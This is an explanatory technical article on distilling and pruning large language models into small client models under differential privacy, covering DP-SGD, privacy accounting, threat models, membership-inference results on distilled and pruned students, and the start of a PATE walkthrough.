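# Distilling and compressing large models into small client models under differential privacy

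## Large models, small models and differential privacy

Private model compression turns a large machine-learning model into a small one while mathematically limiting how much the small model can reveal about the data used to produce it. It combines model-shrinking techniques, mainly distillation and pruning, with differential privacy, a definition of privacy that algorithms usually meet by adding a calculated amount of random noise.

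Suppose a hospital has notes on 50,000 patients and wants software that reads a new note and suggests a diagnosis. A technology company's server runs a language model that does this well, but the model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets), too many for the hospital's one modest machine. The hospital could send every note to the company, but then the company would have them all. It could train a small model from scratch, but according to *PPC-GPT* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2025), most enterprises cannot afford to do so, even for the smallest billion-parameter models. The hospital wants a small model that runs in its own building and does this one task as well as the large one.

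Makers of phone software also want small models. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) compared MobileBERT, a language model for phones with about 25 million parameters, with the models that researchers were then adapting to private data, which were between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. They called for ways to distil these large models into small ones fitted to a specific private task. Speed also matters, because a tool that completes sentences as someone types has to respond within milliseconds.

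The hospital's notes must influence the small model, or it will not suit the hospital's patients. But neural networks can memorise pieces of their training data, and whoever holds the model may be able to extract them.

### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form. The large model acts as teacher and the small one as student. For any input, a model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

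$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

The number $t$ is the temperature. Models normally run at $t=1$, and a higher value flattens the distribution, making very small probabilities large enough to learn from. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which name a single correct answer, while a teacher supplies soft labels, which give its whole distribution over the answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good image model assigns a very low probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one it assigns to a carrot. Such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises, which hard labels omit.

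The student trains on both kinds of label. Flemings and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Text Generation*, write its loss, the quantity that training drives down, in this way:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_S\big)+\lambda\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{(t)}\,\|\,p_S^{(t)}\big)$$

In this loss, $y$ is the true answer, $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's distributions, and the superscript marks distributions at temperature $t$. The cross-entropy, CE, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the true answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is $\sum_i p_{T,i}\log(p_{T,i}/p_{S,i})$, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the true labels. Some papers replace the divergence with a cross-entropy between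 the same two distributions, which differs from it by an amount that does not depend on the student.

The factor $t^2$ lets an engineer try several temperatures without also changing the balance between teacher and true labels. The gradient of the soft term with respect to the student's score for answer $i$ is $(p_{S,i}-p_{T,i})/t$. At high temperatures the numerator also shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so the gradient shrinks as $1/t^2$, and multiplying by $t^2$ cancels this.

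Suppose a note describes fever and a cough, and the possible answers are pneumonia, bronchitis and rib fracture. The true answer is pneumonia. The teacher's scores are 5, 3 and 0. Student A's scores are 2, 0 and 1, and student B's are 2, 1 and 0. With $t=2$, the two terms of the loss are as follows.

| Model | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Rib fracture | Hard-label term | Soft-label term, times $t^2$ |
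|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | | |
| Student A | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The percentages are at $t=1$. At $t=2$ the teacher's become 69.0%, 25.4% and 5.7%. Both students have the same loss on the true label, since each puts 66.5% on pneumonia. Only the soft-label loss penalises student A for ranking a broken rib above bronchitis. With $\lambda=0.5$, the total loss is 0.59 for A and 0.40 for B.

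A language model makes this kind of choice at every step, with its whole vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the possible answers. The hard label is the token that actually came next, and the soft label is the teacher's distribution over the vocabulary. The soft term needs no true labels, so the student can learn from unannotated text, including text unrelated to the hospital's patients. A teacher can also write a rationale, an explanation of its answer, and the student can train to reproduce both.

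### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of the large model itself. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the model. Its most common form, magnitude pruning, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Structured pruning removes entire layers, attention heads (the components that relate one token to another) or part of a layer's width.

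*Differentially Private Model Compression* (Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with BERT, a language model with 12 layers. Structured pruning can drop six of the layers, while unstructured pruning can zero half of the weights across all 12. Both halve the number of nonzero weights, but the resulting models may not run equally fast. The six-layer model needs less computation on any machine, whereas the model with scattered zeros saves time only on hardware and software that can skip them. The advantage of unstructured pruning is that it can remove the least useful weights from anywhere in the model.

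Both kinds usually lose some accuracy, and engineers retrain afterwards to recover it. Private data can enter during that retraining, or earlier, in the choice of what to cut. If the hospital's notes determine which weights are removed, then the pattern of removed weights depends on the notes, even if every remaining weight keeps its value from a public model.

### What differential privacy promises

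Differential privacy is a property of a randomised algorithm. Call the algorithm $M$; it takes a dataset and returns something, such as an average, a sentence or a full set of trained weights. Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

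$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The definition applies in both directions, since either dataset can be $D$. The algorithm returns any given output with similar probability whether or not any one patient's data is included. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets how similar these probabilities must be, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection.

If we ignore $\delta$ for now, and a certain output would appear once in 10,000 runs without Mrs A's note, including her note can raise that to at most 2.7 in 10,000 at $\varepsilon=1$, 20 in 10,000 at $\varepsilon=3$ and 2,981 in 10,000 at $\varepsilon=8$. The same bound limits what an attacker can conclude. An attacker who is initially 50% confident that Mrs A's note was in the data can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ confident after seeing the output, which is 73% for $\varepsilon=1$,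 95% for $\varepsilon=3$ and 99.97% for $\varepsilon=8$.

Read literally, then, $\varepsilon=8$ allows an attacker to become nearly certain. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide by researchers at Google, nevertheless counts values up to 10 as reasonable for machine-learning models, though it calls only values up to 1 "strong". Above 10, it does not consider the guarantee alone enough evidence of anonymity. It concedes that the factor of 22,026 allowed by $\varepsilon=10$ looks dubious, but argues that these figures are ceilings, and probably loose ones. The usual calculation assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate step of training, when in practice the attacker sees only the final model. It also assumes that the attacker knows every other record and has one yes-or-no question left to settle, whereas reconstructing a whole note from scratch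 is far harder. These arguments are less reassuring if such a well-informed attacker is a realistic threat. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) guidance on judging claims of this kind.

The other number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for the bound to fail. The usual advice is to keep it well below one divided by the number of records, because an algorithm could meet the definition and still expose each record outright with probability $\delta$. In that worst case, with 50,000 notes, an average of 0.5 notes would be exposed at $\delta=10^{-5}$ and 0.05 at $\delta=10^{-6}$. Common methods that add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise fail less abruptly, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when the stated one fails.

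The same value of $\varepsilon$ can give different guarantees, because papers define neighbouring datasets differently. The definition above adds or removes one record, while some papers swap one record for another. A swap is one removal plus one addition, so the same $\varepsilon$ gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong under the swap definition.

The guarantee also covers only the dataset that the algorithm treats as private. Nearly all the models in this field were first trained on public web text without noise. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can complete the telephone number of a man whom Tramèr and colleagues call Peter W., because he once posted it in a document online. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on customers' messages with a strong privacy guarantee, the model would still complete his number. The company's claim would be true of the messages, but Peter W. could still reasonably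 object.

### Training with noise

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the version that later work builds on. Ordinary training takes a random group of examples, computes for each the gradient (the direction in weight space that raises the loss on that example fastest), averages the gradients and takes a small step the opposite way. DP-SGD alters this in two places. For each example $x_i$ in the group, with gradient $g_i$, it first computes a clipped gradient

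$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max\big(1,\;\lVert g_i\rVert_2/C\big)}$$

and then updates the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\cdot\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_{i}\bar g_i+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the group size, $\eta$ the step size, $C$ the clipping threshold and $\sigma$ the noise scale.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the model. With $C=1$, a gradient of $(3,4)$, whose length is 5, shrinks to $(0.6,0.8)$, whose length is 1; a gradient shorter than 1 stays the same. Adding or removing one patient's note can therefore change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most $C$ in length. DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every coordinate to hide a change of that size. Engineers often clip the average gradient for stability, but that doesn't limit any one example's share of the average, so DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient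 separately, which takes more time and memory.

Abadi and colleagues considered training normally and adding noise only to the final weights. They rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how much a neural network's final weights depend on any one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. They add noise during training instead, where clipping limits the norm of each example's gradient to $C$.

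Each step uses only a random sample of the records, so any given note is left out of most steps, and the uncertainty about which steps include it strengthens the privacy guarantee. This holds only if the sampling is actually random. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that many practitioners instead shuffle the data and go through it in order, then report the smaller $\varepsilon$ that random sampling would give. A larger $\sigma$ gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ and usually a less accurate model.

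Some private choices, such as which word to substitute for another in a sentence, do not produce numbers. The usual tool for these choices is the exponential mechanism, which picks an item at random and makes better-scoring items more likely.

### Composition and post-processing

Two rules govern what happens when a method uses private data in several stages, as compression usually does.

Privacy losses on the same data add up, a property called composition. If a hospital trains a teacher on its notes with $(\varepsilon,\delta)=(2,10^{-6})$ and then uses the same notes to train a student with $(1,10^{-6})$, the combined process is $(3,\,2\times10^{-6})$-private. This sum is an upper limit, and more careful accounting gives smaller totals, which makes the thousands of steps in DP-SGD practical. If the stages use disjoint records, such as one ward's patients for one model and another ward's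 for the second, the total is the larger of the two losses.

Under the post-processing property, nothing done to a private output can weaken its guarantee, provided that the private data are not used again. If $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private, so is $F(M(D))$ for any function $F$ that does not otherwise depend on $D$. The hospital can therefore publish a privately trained model, and the guarantee holds whatever an attacker does with the weights. Flemings and Annavaram use this property in their method. They train the teacher with DP-SGD, generate synthetic text with it, and train the student on that text with ordinary, noise-free methods. The student has the same $\varepsilon$ as the teacher.

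The proviso about further use is easy to overlook. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a teacher on its notes without noise, then distils it into a student with DP-SGD, which clips each gradient and adds noise. The student is not private, as Mireshghallah and colleagues explain. Clipping limits the direct influence of Mrs A's note on the student, but the teacher has already learned from her note, so its soft labels for every other patient's note may carry information about hers. Removing her from the data would change the teacher and therefore all the gradients in every group, each possibly by the clipping threshold or more, while the noise is only large enough to hide a change in one gradient.

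### What counts as one record

The definition of differential privacy involves adding or removing one record but does not specify what counts as a record. This choice, called the privacy unit, can matter more than the value of $\varepsilon$. In work on language, the unit may be a token, an example (one note, one message or one training sequence), or all of one user's data.

A privacy guarantee for a small unit, such as one example, weakens quickly when applied to a larger one, such as a person. If training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private for single examples and one person contributed $k$ of them, that person is guaranteed only $(k\varepsilon,\;k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta)$-privacy. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, each user supplies at most 20 examples and training satisfies $\varepsilon=2$ with $\delta=10^{-24}$. The guarantee for a whole user is then $\varepsilon=40$ and $\delta=4.7\times10^{-6}$.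 A hospital whose chronic patients have 20 notes each would do better with a method that clips each patient's total contribution and adds noise, or with a lower cap on notes per patient.

DP-SGD applied to a language model typically protects one row of the training batch, and the length of a row is a technical setting. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore gives different guarantees for rows of 32 tokens and rows of 128 tokens, and a long note may span several rows.

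Tokens are the weakest of the three privacy units. If a hospital disguises each word of a 200-word note with $\varepsilon=3$ per word, simple composition gives a bound of $\varepsilon=600$ for the whole note, which guarantees essentially no privacy. Hiding individual words also does not hide a note's meaning. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of privacy in language models, that attackers can infer sensitive facts from context even after explicit identifiers are removed. A note that never names HIV can still reveal the diagnosis by listing the patient's antiretroviral drugs.

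### The server and the outsider

Two parties might learn something about the hospital's patients, and they see different things.

One possible attacker is the company's server, while it helps to build the small model. Fan and colleagues assume that it is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the agreed protocol but may try to extract private data from whatever it receives, which could be raw notes, disguised notes or model updates. The other is an outsider who gets hold of the finished small model, perhaps a clinic with a licensed copy or a thief with a stolen laptop. The outsider sees none of the messages sent to the server, but can study the model for as long as they like. They might use membership inference to guess whether a given record was in the training data. Abadi and colleagues designed DP-SGD against a strong form of this attacker, who knows exactly how training worked, has all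 the parameters and may even control the rest of the training data. They had phones in mind, since anyone who has a device can inspect the model stored on it.

A method that protects private data from the server may not protect it from outsiders who obtain the final model. In the design of Fan and colleagues, the client disguises its text with the exponential mechanism before sending it, so the server sees only noisy text. The server writes synthetic examples from this text, uses them to prune and retrain a model, and sends the small model back. The client then retrains the small model on its original private data, with no noise. This step makes sense for accuracy, and it is harmless as long as the model stays with the client. But the private data's influence on the final weights is now unbounded, so a copy released to anyone else carries no differential-privacy guarantee, however small the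 $\varepsilon$ on the messages was.

In the reverse failure, the hospital uploads all its notes in the clear, and the company trains the small model with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=1$. An outsider with the model learns very little about any patient, but the company can read every note. Tramèr and colleagues call a guarantee on the trained model orthogonal to the question of who sees the data during training and use.

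Both protections hold at once if the disguised text is the only thing anyone ever derives from the notes. The server's model, and any smaller model made from it, then inherit the text's guarantee for the same privacy unit, because of the post-processing property. The inherited guarantee no longer holds if a model is retrained on the raw notes.

NIST's blog post *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, about training across many data owners without pooling their data, makes the same distinction in different terms. Input privacy protects what participants send during training, while output privacy protects what the trained model reveals. Cryptography can hide the messages completely without reducing what the trained model leaks. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, therefore says that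 a complete system must combine input and output privacy.

Privacy guarantees also differ in whom the data owners have to trust. In the central model, a trusted party holds the raw records and adds noise before releasing anything. DP-SGD normally works this way, and this model needs the least noise. In the local model, each owner adds noise before sending data, so owners don't have to trust anyone else, but accuracy usually suffers badly. Distributed schemes fall between the two. Each participant adds a little noise, and a secure protocol shows the server only the sum. If the hospital can run the noisy training itself, it can act as the trusted party. If the training has to happen on the company's machines, the central model requires the hospital to trust the company.

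Tramèr and colleagues describe a trade-off between protecting the training data and protecting users' queries. A developer can fine-tune a very large model with a strong privacy guarantee for the training data, but users must then send their queries to a remote server. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune a small model that runs on each user's device, so the queries stay there. But reaching the same accuracy may require removing most of the noise, which weakens the guarantee for the training data. Private compression is an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

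Designers of such methods can add the noise in several places, including the teacher's answers. In PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), as Mireshghallah and colleagues summarise it, several teachers train on separate parts of the private data and the student learns from a noisy combination of their answers. All the placements in the table, except adding noise to the client's outgoing text, are for settings where whoever runs the training is allowed to see the records.

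| Where the noise goes | What happens | Does it protect against an outsider with the small model? | Does it protect against a server that receives the client's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | Noise enters the teachers' combined answers before the student learns from them (PATE) | Yes, if the student learns from nothing else that is private | No |
| Teacher's training | The teacher trains with DP-SGD and writes synthetic text for the student (Flemings and Annavaram) | Yes, by post-processing | No |
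| Student's training | The student trains with DP-SGD | Only if the teacher never saw the records, or trained with noise too (Mireshghallah and colleagues) | No |
| Pruning | DP-SGD runs throughout the rounds of training and cutting (Mireshghallah and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Client's text | The client disguises its text before sending it (Fan and colleagues) | Only if nobody retrains on the raw records | Yes, up to the chosen $\varepsilon$ and privacy unit |

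## What a distilled or pruned model reveals when no noise is added

People often treat distillation as a privacy measure in itself. Suppose the hospital trains a teacher on its notes without noise, keeps the teacher in-house and uses it to label public text. The student learns only from the labelled text and never sees a note, so people often assume that it cannot reveal one. The hospital also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with DP-SGD.

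This argument is partly sound. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that the student is a post-processing of the teacher, so the best attack on the student can be no stronger than the best attack on the teacher. But a teacher trained without noise may leak a great deal, and this bound allows the student to leak just as much. Researchers measure the actual leakage by attacking students.

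### How membership inference works and how researchers score it

The attacker has the finished student and one record, say Mrs A's note, and wants to know whether the teacher trained on it. The simplest attack computes the student's loss on the note. Models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on, and a student that imitates its teacher picks up some of this difference. But a routine note has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, so better attacks correct for how hard the note is to predict.

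The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, makes this correction by experiment. The attacker gathers similar data and trains many shadow models, half of them with the note and half without. For each one the attacker records the logit for the note's correct answer, then fits a bell curve to each half. If the target model's logit is $s$, the membership score is

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

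Suppose the logits average 6 for models that trained on the note and 4 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A target model with a logit of 5.5 scores $e^{1}\approx 2.7$, meaning that this logit is 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the note as if it did not.

Jagielski and colleagues adapted LiRA to distillation in two ways. Transfer LiRA trains only shadow teachers and applies their curves to the student. End-to-End LiRA also distils each shadow teacher into a shadow student, which imitates the real distillation process more closely but requires the attacker to know the student's training set.

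Researchers score an attack by running it on records whose membership status they know. If it flags 100 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, its true positive rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 1%. A random guesser would flag the same share of both groups. Moving the threshold for flagging a record changes both rates, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

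An attack that identifies a few patients as members with near certainty but is useless on the rest has an AUC close to 0.5, so the AUC can hide serious harm to those few. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. In the example above, the attack misses 900 members, but 91% of the people it flags were in the data.

### What a student picks up from its teacher

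Jagielski and colleagues divided four datasets between teachers and students. They removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then gave 30,000 of the remaining images to the teacher and 14,725 to the student. They attacked more than 1,000 models, which let them calculate a success rate for each record.

Distillation reduced the attack's accuracy on average, but many records were almost as exposed in the student as in the teacher. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on Purchase100 (shopping records) and less than 4 on Texas100 (hospital stays). Records that were easy to attack in the teacher tended to be easy to attack in the student.

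The teacher's soft labels carry information about its training data to the student. In one test, the attacker saw only the teacher's soft labels for other images, and neither model's predictions on the target image, a red parrot. Using the ten most informative of these labels, the attacker guessed with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds. Similarly, a teacher that learned a rare diagnosis from Mrs A's note might give that diagnosis slightly more probability on any public text that mentions similar symptoms.

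The risk of leakage was higher when the student's data contained near-duplicates of the teacher's training data. A hospital that uses its teacher model to label "public" text resembling its own notes should therefore expect more leakage than one that uses unrelated text.

The hospital could also take a public teacher and use its own notes only to train the student. Distillation then gives the notes little protection, since the student trains on them directly. Even an attacker who had to train a substitute for the teacher identified about 1% of the student's training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate of guessing.

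### Six ways to distil a language model

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, ran this kind of test on language models using Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers that Databricks employees wrote for tasks such as brainstorming, classification and summarisation. They used 5,500 records as the teacher's private data and another 5,500 as the student's public data. The attacks had to tell 1,000 of the teacher's records from 1,000 that neither model had trained on.

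Zhang and colleagues distilled three teachers, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-2.7B and LLaMA-2 7B, with six techniques that differ in the text the student trains on and in the loss. The GPT-2 students had 774, 355 or 124 million parameters, the OPT students 1.3, 0.3 or 0.1 billion, and the LLaMA student 3 billion. Forward KL is the divergence in ordinary distillation, $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$, and reverse KL swaps the two distributions.

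They tried seven attacks on every student. The table shows results for the attack that was usually strongest on the GPT-2 and OPT models. This attack compares the student's loss on a record with the loss of StableLM, a public language model, and flags records that the student predicts unusually well for their difficulty.

| Technique | Text the student trains on | Loss | AUC, GPT-2 774M student | AUC, OPT-1.3B student | Members found at 1% false positives, OPT-1.3B student |
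|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | Public records | Forward KL | 0.76 | 0.74 | 2.3% |
| SeqKD | Teacher's answers to public prompts | Forward KL | 0.67 | 0.75 | 10% |
| GKD | Public records | Mix of forward and reverse KL | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.2% |
| ImitKD | Student's own answers to public prompts | Forward KL | 0.76 | 0.81 | 4.5% |
| MiniLLM | Public records and student's answers | Reverse KL | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.1% |
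| DistiLLM | The same, in changing proportions | Reverse KL against a blend of teacher and student | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.7% |
| *Attack on the teacher itself* | | | 0.98 | 0.96 | 69% |

Every student leaked much less than its teacher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the techniques protects the teacher's training data, and the attack AUCs support this for most of the students. But at a false positive rate of 1%, attacks on the OPT-1.3B students distilled with GKD and MiniLLM were barely distinguishable from guessing. The teachers had also trained on only 5,500 records and were extremely easy to attack, so a teacher trained on more data might leak less through its students.

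SeqKD leaked the most about membership at low false positive rates. Its student trains on text that the teacher writes, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the teacher sometimes reproduces sentences from its private data. Shrinking the OPT student from 1.3 billion to 0.1 billion parameters lowered the AUC under SeqKD from 0.75 to 0.64, but the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate fell only from 10% to 9.4%. Shrinking also reduced quality. Averaged over the techniques, the largest OPT student kept 98% of the teacher's score on the study's quality tests, while the smallest kept 83%.

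The AUC alone is not enough to judge how much the LLaMA student leaks. No attack on it exceeded an AUC of 0.58 with any distillation technique, but one attack on the SeqKD version found 6.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Forward KL gave the highest AUCs and reverse KL the lowest, possibly because forward KL heavily penalises a student for missing any answer the teacher favours, including memorised ones, while reverse KL lets the student ignore some of them. Training on more of the student's own answers raised the risk. Going from none to all increased the AUC from 0.69 to 0.76 on the GPT-2 774M student and from 0.76 to 0.83 on OPT-1.3B. MiniLLM and DistiLLM therefore use a loss that lowers the risk, but they also train on the student's own answers, which raises it.

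### Membership and memorisation

An attacker may want to recover the text of a note rather than learn whether the note was in the data. Zhang and colleagues gave the teacher and student models the beginning of a private record and counted how many of the next 32 tokens each reproduced. For 11.35% of the records, the student reproduced exactly as many tokens as the teacher. This doesn't mean that the student reproduced 11.35% of the records in full, because the figure doesn't measure how many tokens the models reproduced.

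Membership inference worked best on creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, with AUCs close to 0.90, and worst on classification, summarisation and closed question answering (questions about a supplied passage), with AUCs under 0.60. But classification and closed question answering had the most memorisation. This may be because their answers are easy to reproduce. A closed question's answer is usually in the passage, so a model can produce the exact words without having trained on them. The test had no untrained model for comparison.

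Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, compared a distilled student with a model of the same size trained directly on the same texts. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web texts, then distilled a 1.4-billion-parameter student on those texts. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens, continued with exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the texts, the directly trained model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Almost all of the student's memorised texts were highly compressible ones that the other two models had also memorised.

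So if a small model has to train on private text anyway, distilling it can reduce verbatim copying, although the 0.07% is still 706 texts. The kind of label also mattered. A student trained on soft labels memorised 18 of the texts that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model had not, while one trained on the teacher's written answers memorised 50. This agrees with the poor result for SeqKD.

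Adjusting the temperature is not a simple remedy. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced verbatim memorisation, but Jagielski and colleagues found that a lower temperature made membership inference slightly harder. In the latter study, the true positive rate fell by a factor of about four as the temperature fell from 4 to 0.1.

### Whether pruning raises or lowers the risk

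Pruning removes weights and may remove some memorised data with them, but published results conflict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Against Membership Inference Attack* that their pruning algorithm lowered attack accuracy by up to 13.6%. Yuan and Zhang (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, based on 255 pruned models covering seven datasets, four network designs and four pruning methods.

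Yuan and Zhang studied the usual practice of training a model, pruning it and then retraining it on the same data. Retraining gives the model another chance to memorise the records, with fewer weights to fit them. In one image model that had lost 70% of its weights, the gap in confidence between members and non-members was wider than before pruning. Both studies' findings can be correct because they used different procedures. Yuan and Zhang's finding applies more directly to a hospital that prunes a model and retrains it on its own notes.

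In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest weights from Pythia language models without retraining them, then measured how often the models completed training text word for word. In the 12-billion-parameter model, pruning across all layers lowered this rate from 2.2% to 1.4% and raised perplexity from 7.4 to 8.2. Pruning only the attention layers lowered the rate to 0.8% but raised perplexity to 10.8. Gupta and colleagues present pruning as a defence against membership inference but did not run such an attack. Their figures for one unpruned model also vary threefold between sets of runs, so small differences between their pruning methods mean little.

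Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, did run the attack, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on synthetic records containing personal details. The attack's AUC was 0.952 before pruning. Removing between 0.8% and 3.2% of neurons at random lowered it to between 0.873 and 0.932. Removing neurons that responded specifically to personal details lowered it further, to between 0.725 and 0.827. With 1.6% of neurons removed this way, an attack that searched the model's output for names from the training data found 59 instead of 474.

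That is a large reduction, but 0.725 is still well above random guessing. Pruning aimed at people's names also did little to protect places and organisations. Shaaban and Elmahallawy warn that the removed content may resurface after further training or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).

### What a pruning mask can carry

A pruning mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, that records which weights are kept. If the hospital uses its notes to choose the mask, the mask alone can reveal information about a patient.

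Suppose the hospital scores two weights by their average importance over all notes and removes the one with the lower score. Without Mrs A's note, weight 1 scores 0.50 and weight 2 scores 0.51, so the hospital removes weight 1. Her note raises weight 1's score to 0.52, so the hospital removes weight 2 instead. An attacker who knows the other notes can compute both masks and tell from the published one whether her note was included. Since the rule involves no randomness, it does not satisfy $\varepsilon$-differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$.

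A mask that removes 70% of a million weights can also hold up to 881,000 bits, or about 110 kilobytes, which is enough for about ninety 200-word notes. An ordinary pruning rule would presumably store very little about patients in the mask, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

*PriPrune* (2023) measures how much pruned models leak in federated learning, where each device sends the server only model updates. A standard attack that tries to rebuild a device's images from its update failed even when random pruning had removed only 20% of the weights. The paper's own attack also recovers the pruning mask, which records the weights that were removed. It extracted more information than a comparable attack without this step, at every pruning rate and for all six pruning methods tested.

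### What an attack can establish

The standard attack's failure in that study did not mean the images were safe, and a failed membership inference attack can mislead in the same way. MoPe, one of the seven attacks that Zhang and colleagues used, adds noise to a model's weights and measures how the loss changes. On the GPT-2 XL teacher, it had an AUC of 0.61 and found 0.2% of members at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would find 1%. The StableLM attack found 62% of members in the same model, so a hospital that had tried only MoPe might have wrongly judged the model safe to release.

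A successful membership inference attack proves leakage only if members and non-members differ in nothing but membership. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compared 12 pairs of released teachers and students and found no consistent difference in attack accuracy. But one attack on BERT was right only 10.3% of the time in a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%, so reversing its answers would make it right almost 90% of the time. The members were passages from books and the non-members came from a much later set of instructions, so the attack could have been separating two kinds of text. Cui and colleagues also chose their decision thresholds at random. For both reasons, their results are weak evidence about whether distillation increases or reduces leakage.

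A sound success can also put a number on the leak. If a training process is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private, then the definition of differential privacy implies, for any attack,

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The attack on the OPT-1.3B student trained with SeqKD found 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Leaving aside sampling error and the tiny $\delta$, no process with $\varepsilon$ below $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ could have produced that result. For the teacher, at 69%, the minimum is about 4.2. These are lower limits, and a better attack could only raise them. An upper limit has to come from a proof about the training process, and without noise there is nothing to base one on.

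## Adding noise to the teacher's answers

The hospital can train the teacher without adding noise and still protect its notes if the student learns only from public inputs and noisy versions of the teacher's answers. Each answer draws on the private notes, so it uses up some of the privacy budget. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced PATE, the best-known method of this kind.

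### PATE step by step

Suppose the student has to choose between pneumonia, bronchitis and rib fracture.

1. The hospital splits its 50,000 notes into 250 shards of 200 notes each, with no note in two shards.
2. It trains one teacher on each shard, without noise. The teachers can be any kind of model.
3. For a public note $x$, each teacher votes for one diagnosis, and the hospital counts the votes $n_j(x)$ for each diagnosis $j$.
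4. It adds random noise to every count and releases only the diagnosis with the highest noisy count.
5. The student trains on the public notes with these labels. The hospital releases the student and keeps the teachers and the vote counts secret.

The released label is

$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\big\{n_j(x)+\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)\big\}$$

where $\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is a draw from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has an average size of $1/\gamma$.

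Mrs A's note is in one shard, so it can affect only one teacher. Even if it changes that teacher completely, one count falls by one and another rises by one, and the noise only has to hide a change of that size. Each answer is then $(2\gamma,0)$-private. Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and noise of scale 20, so $\gamma=0.05$ and an answer costs at most $\varepsilon=0.1$. (Their text gives 0.05, but their theorem gives 0.1.)

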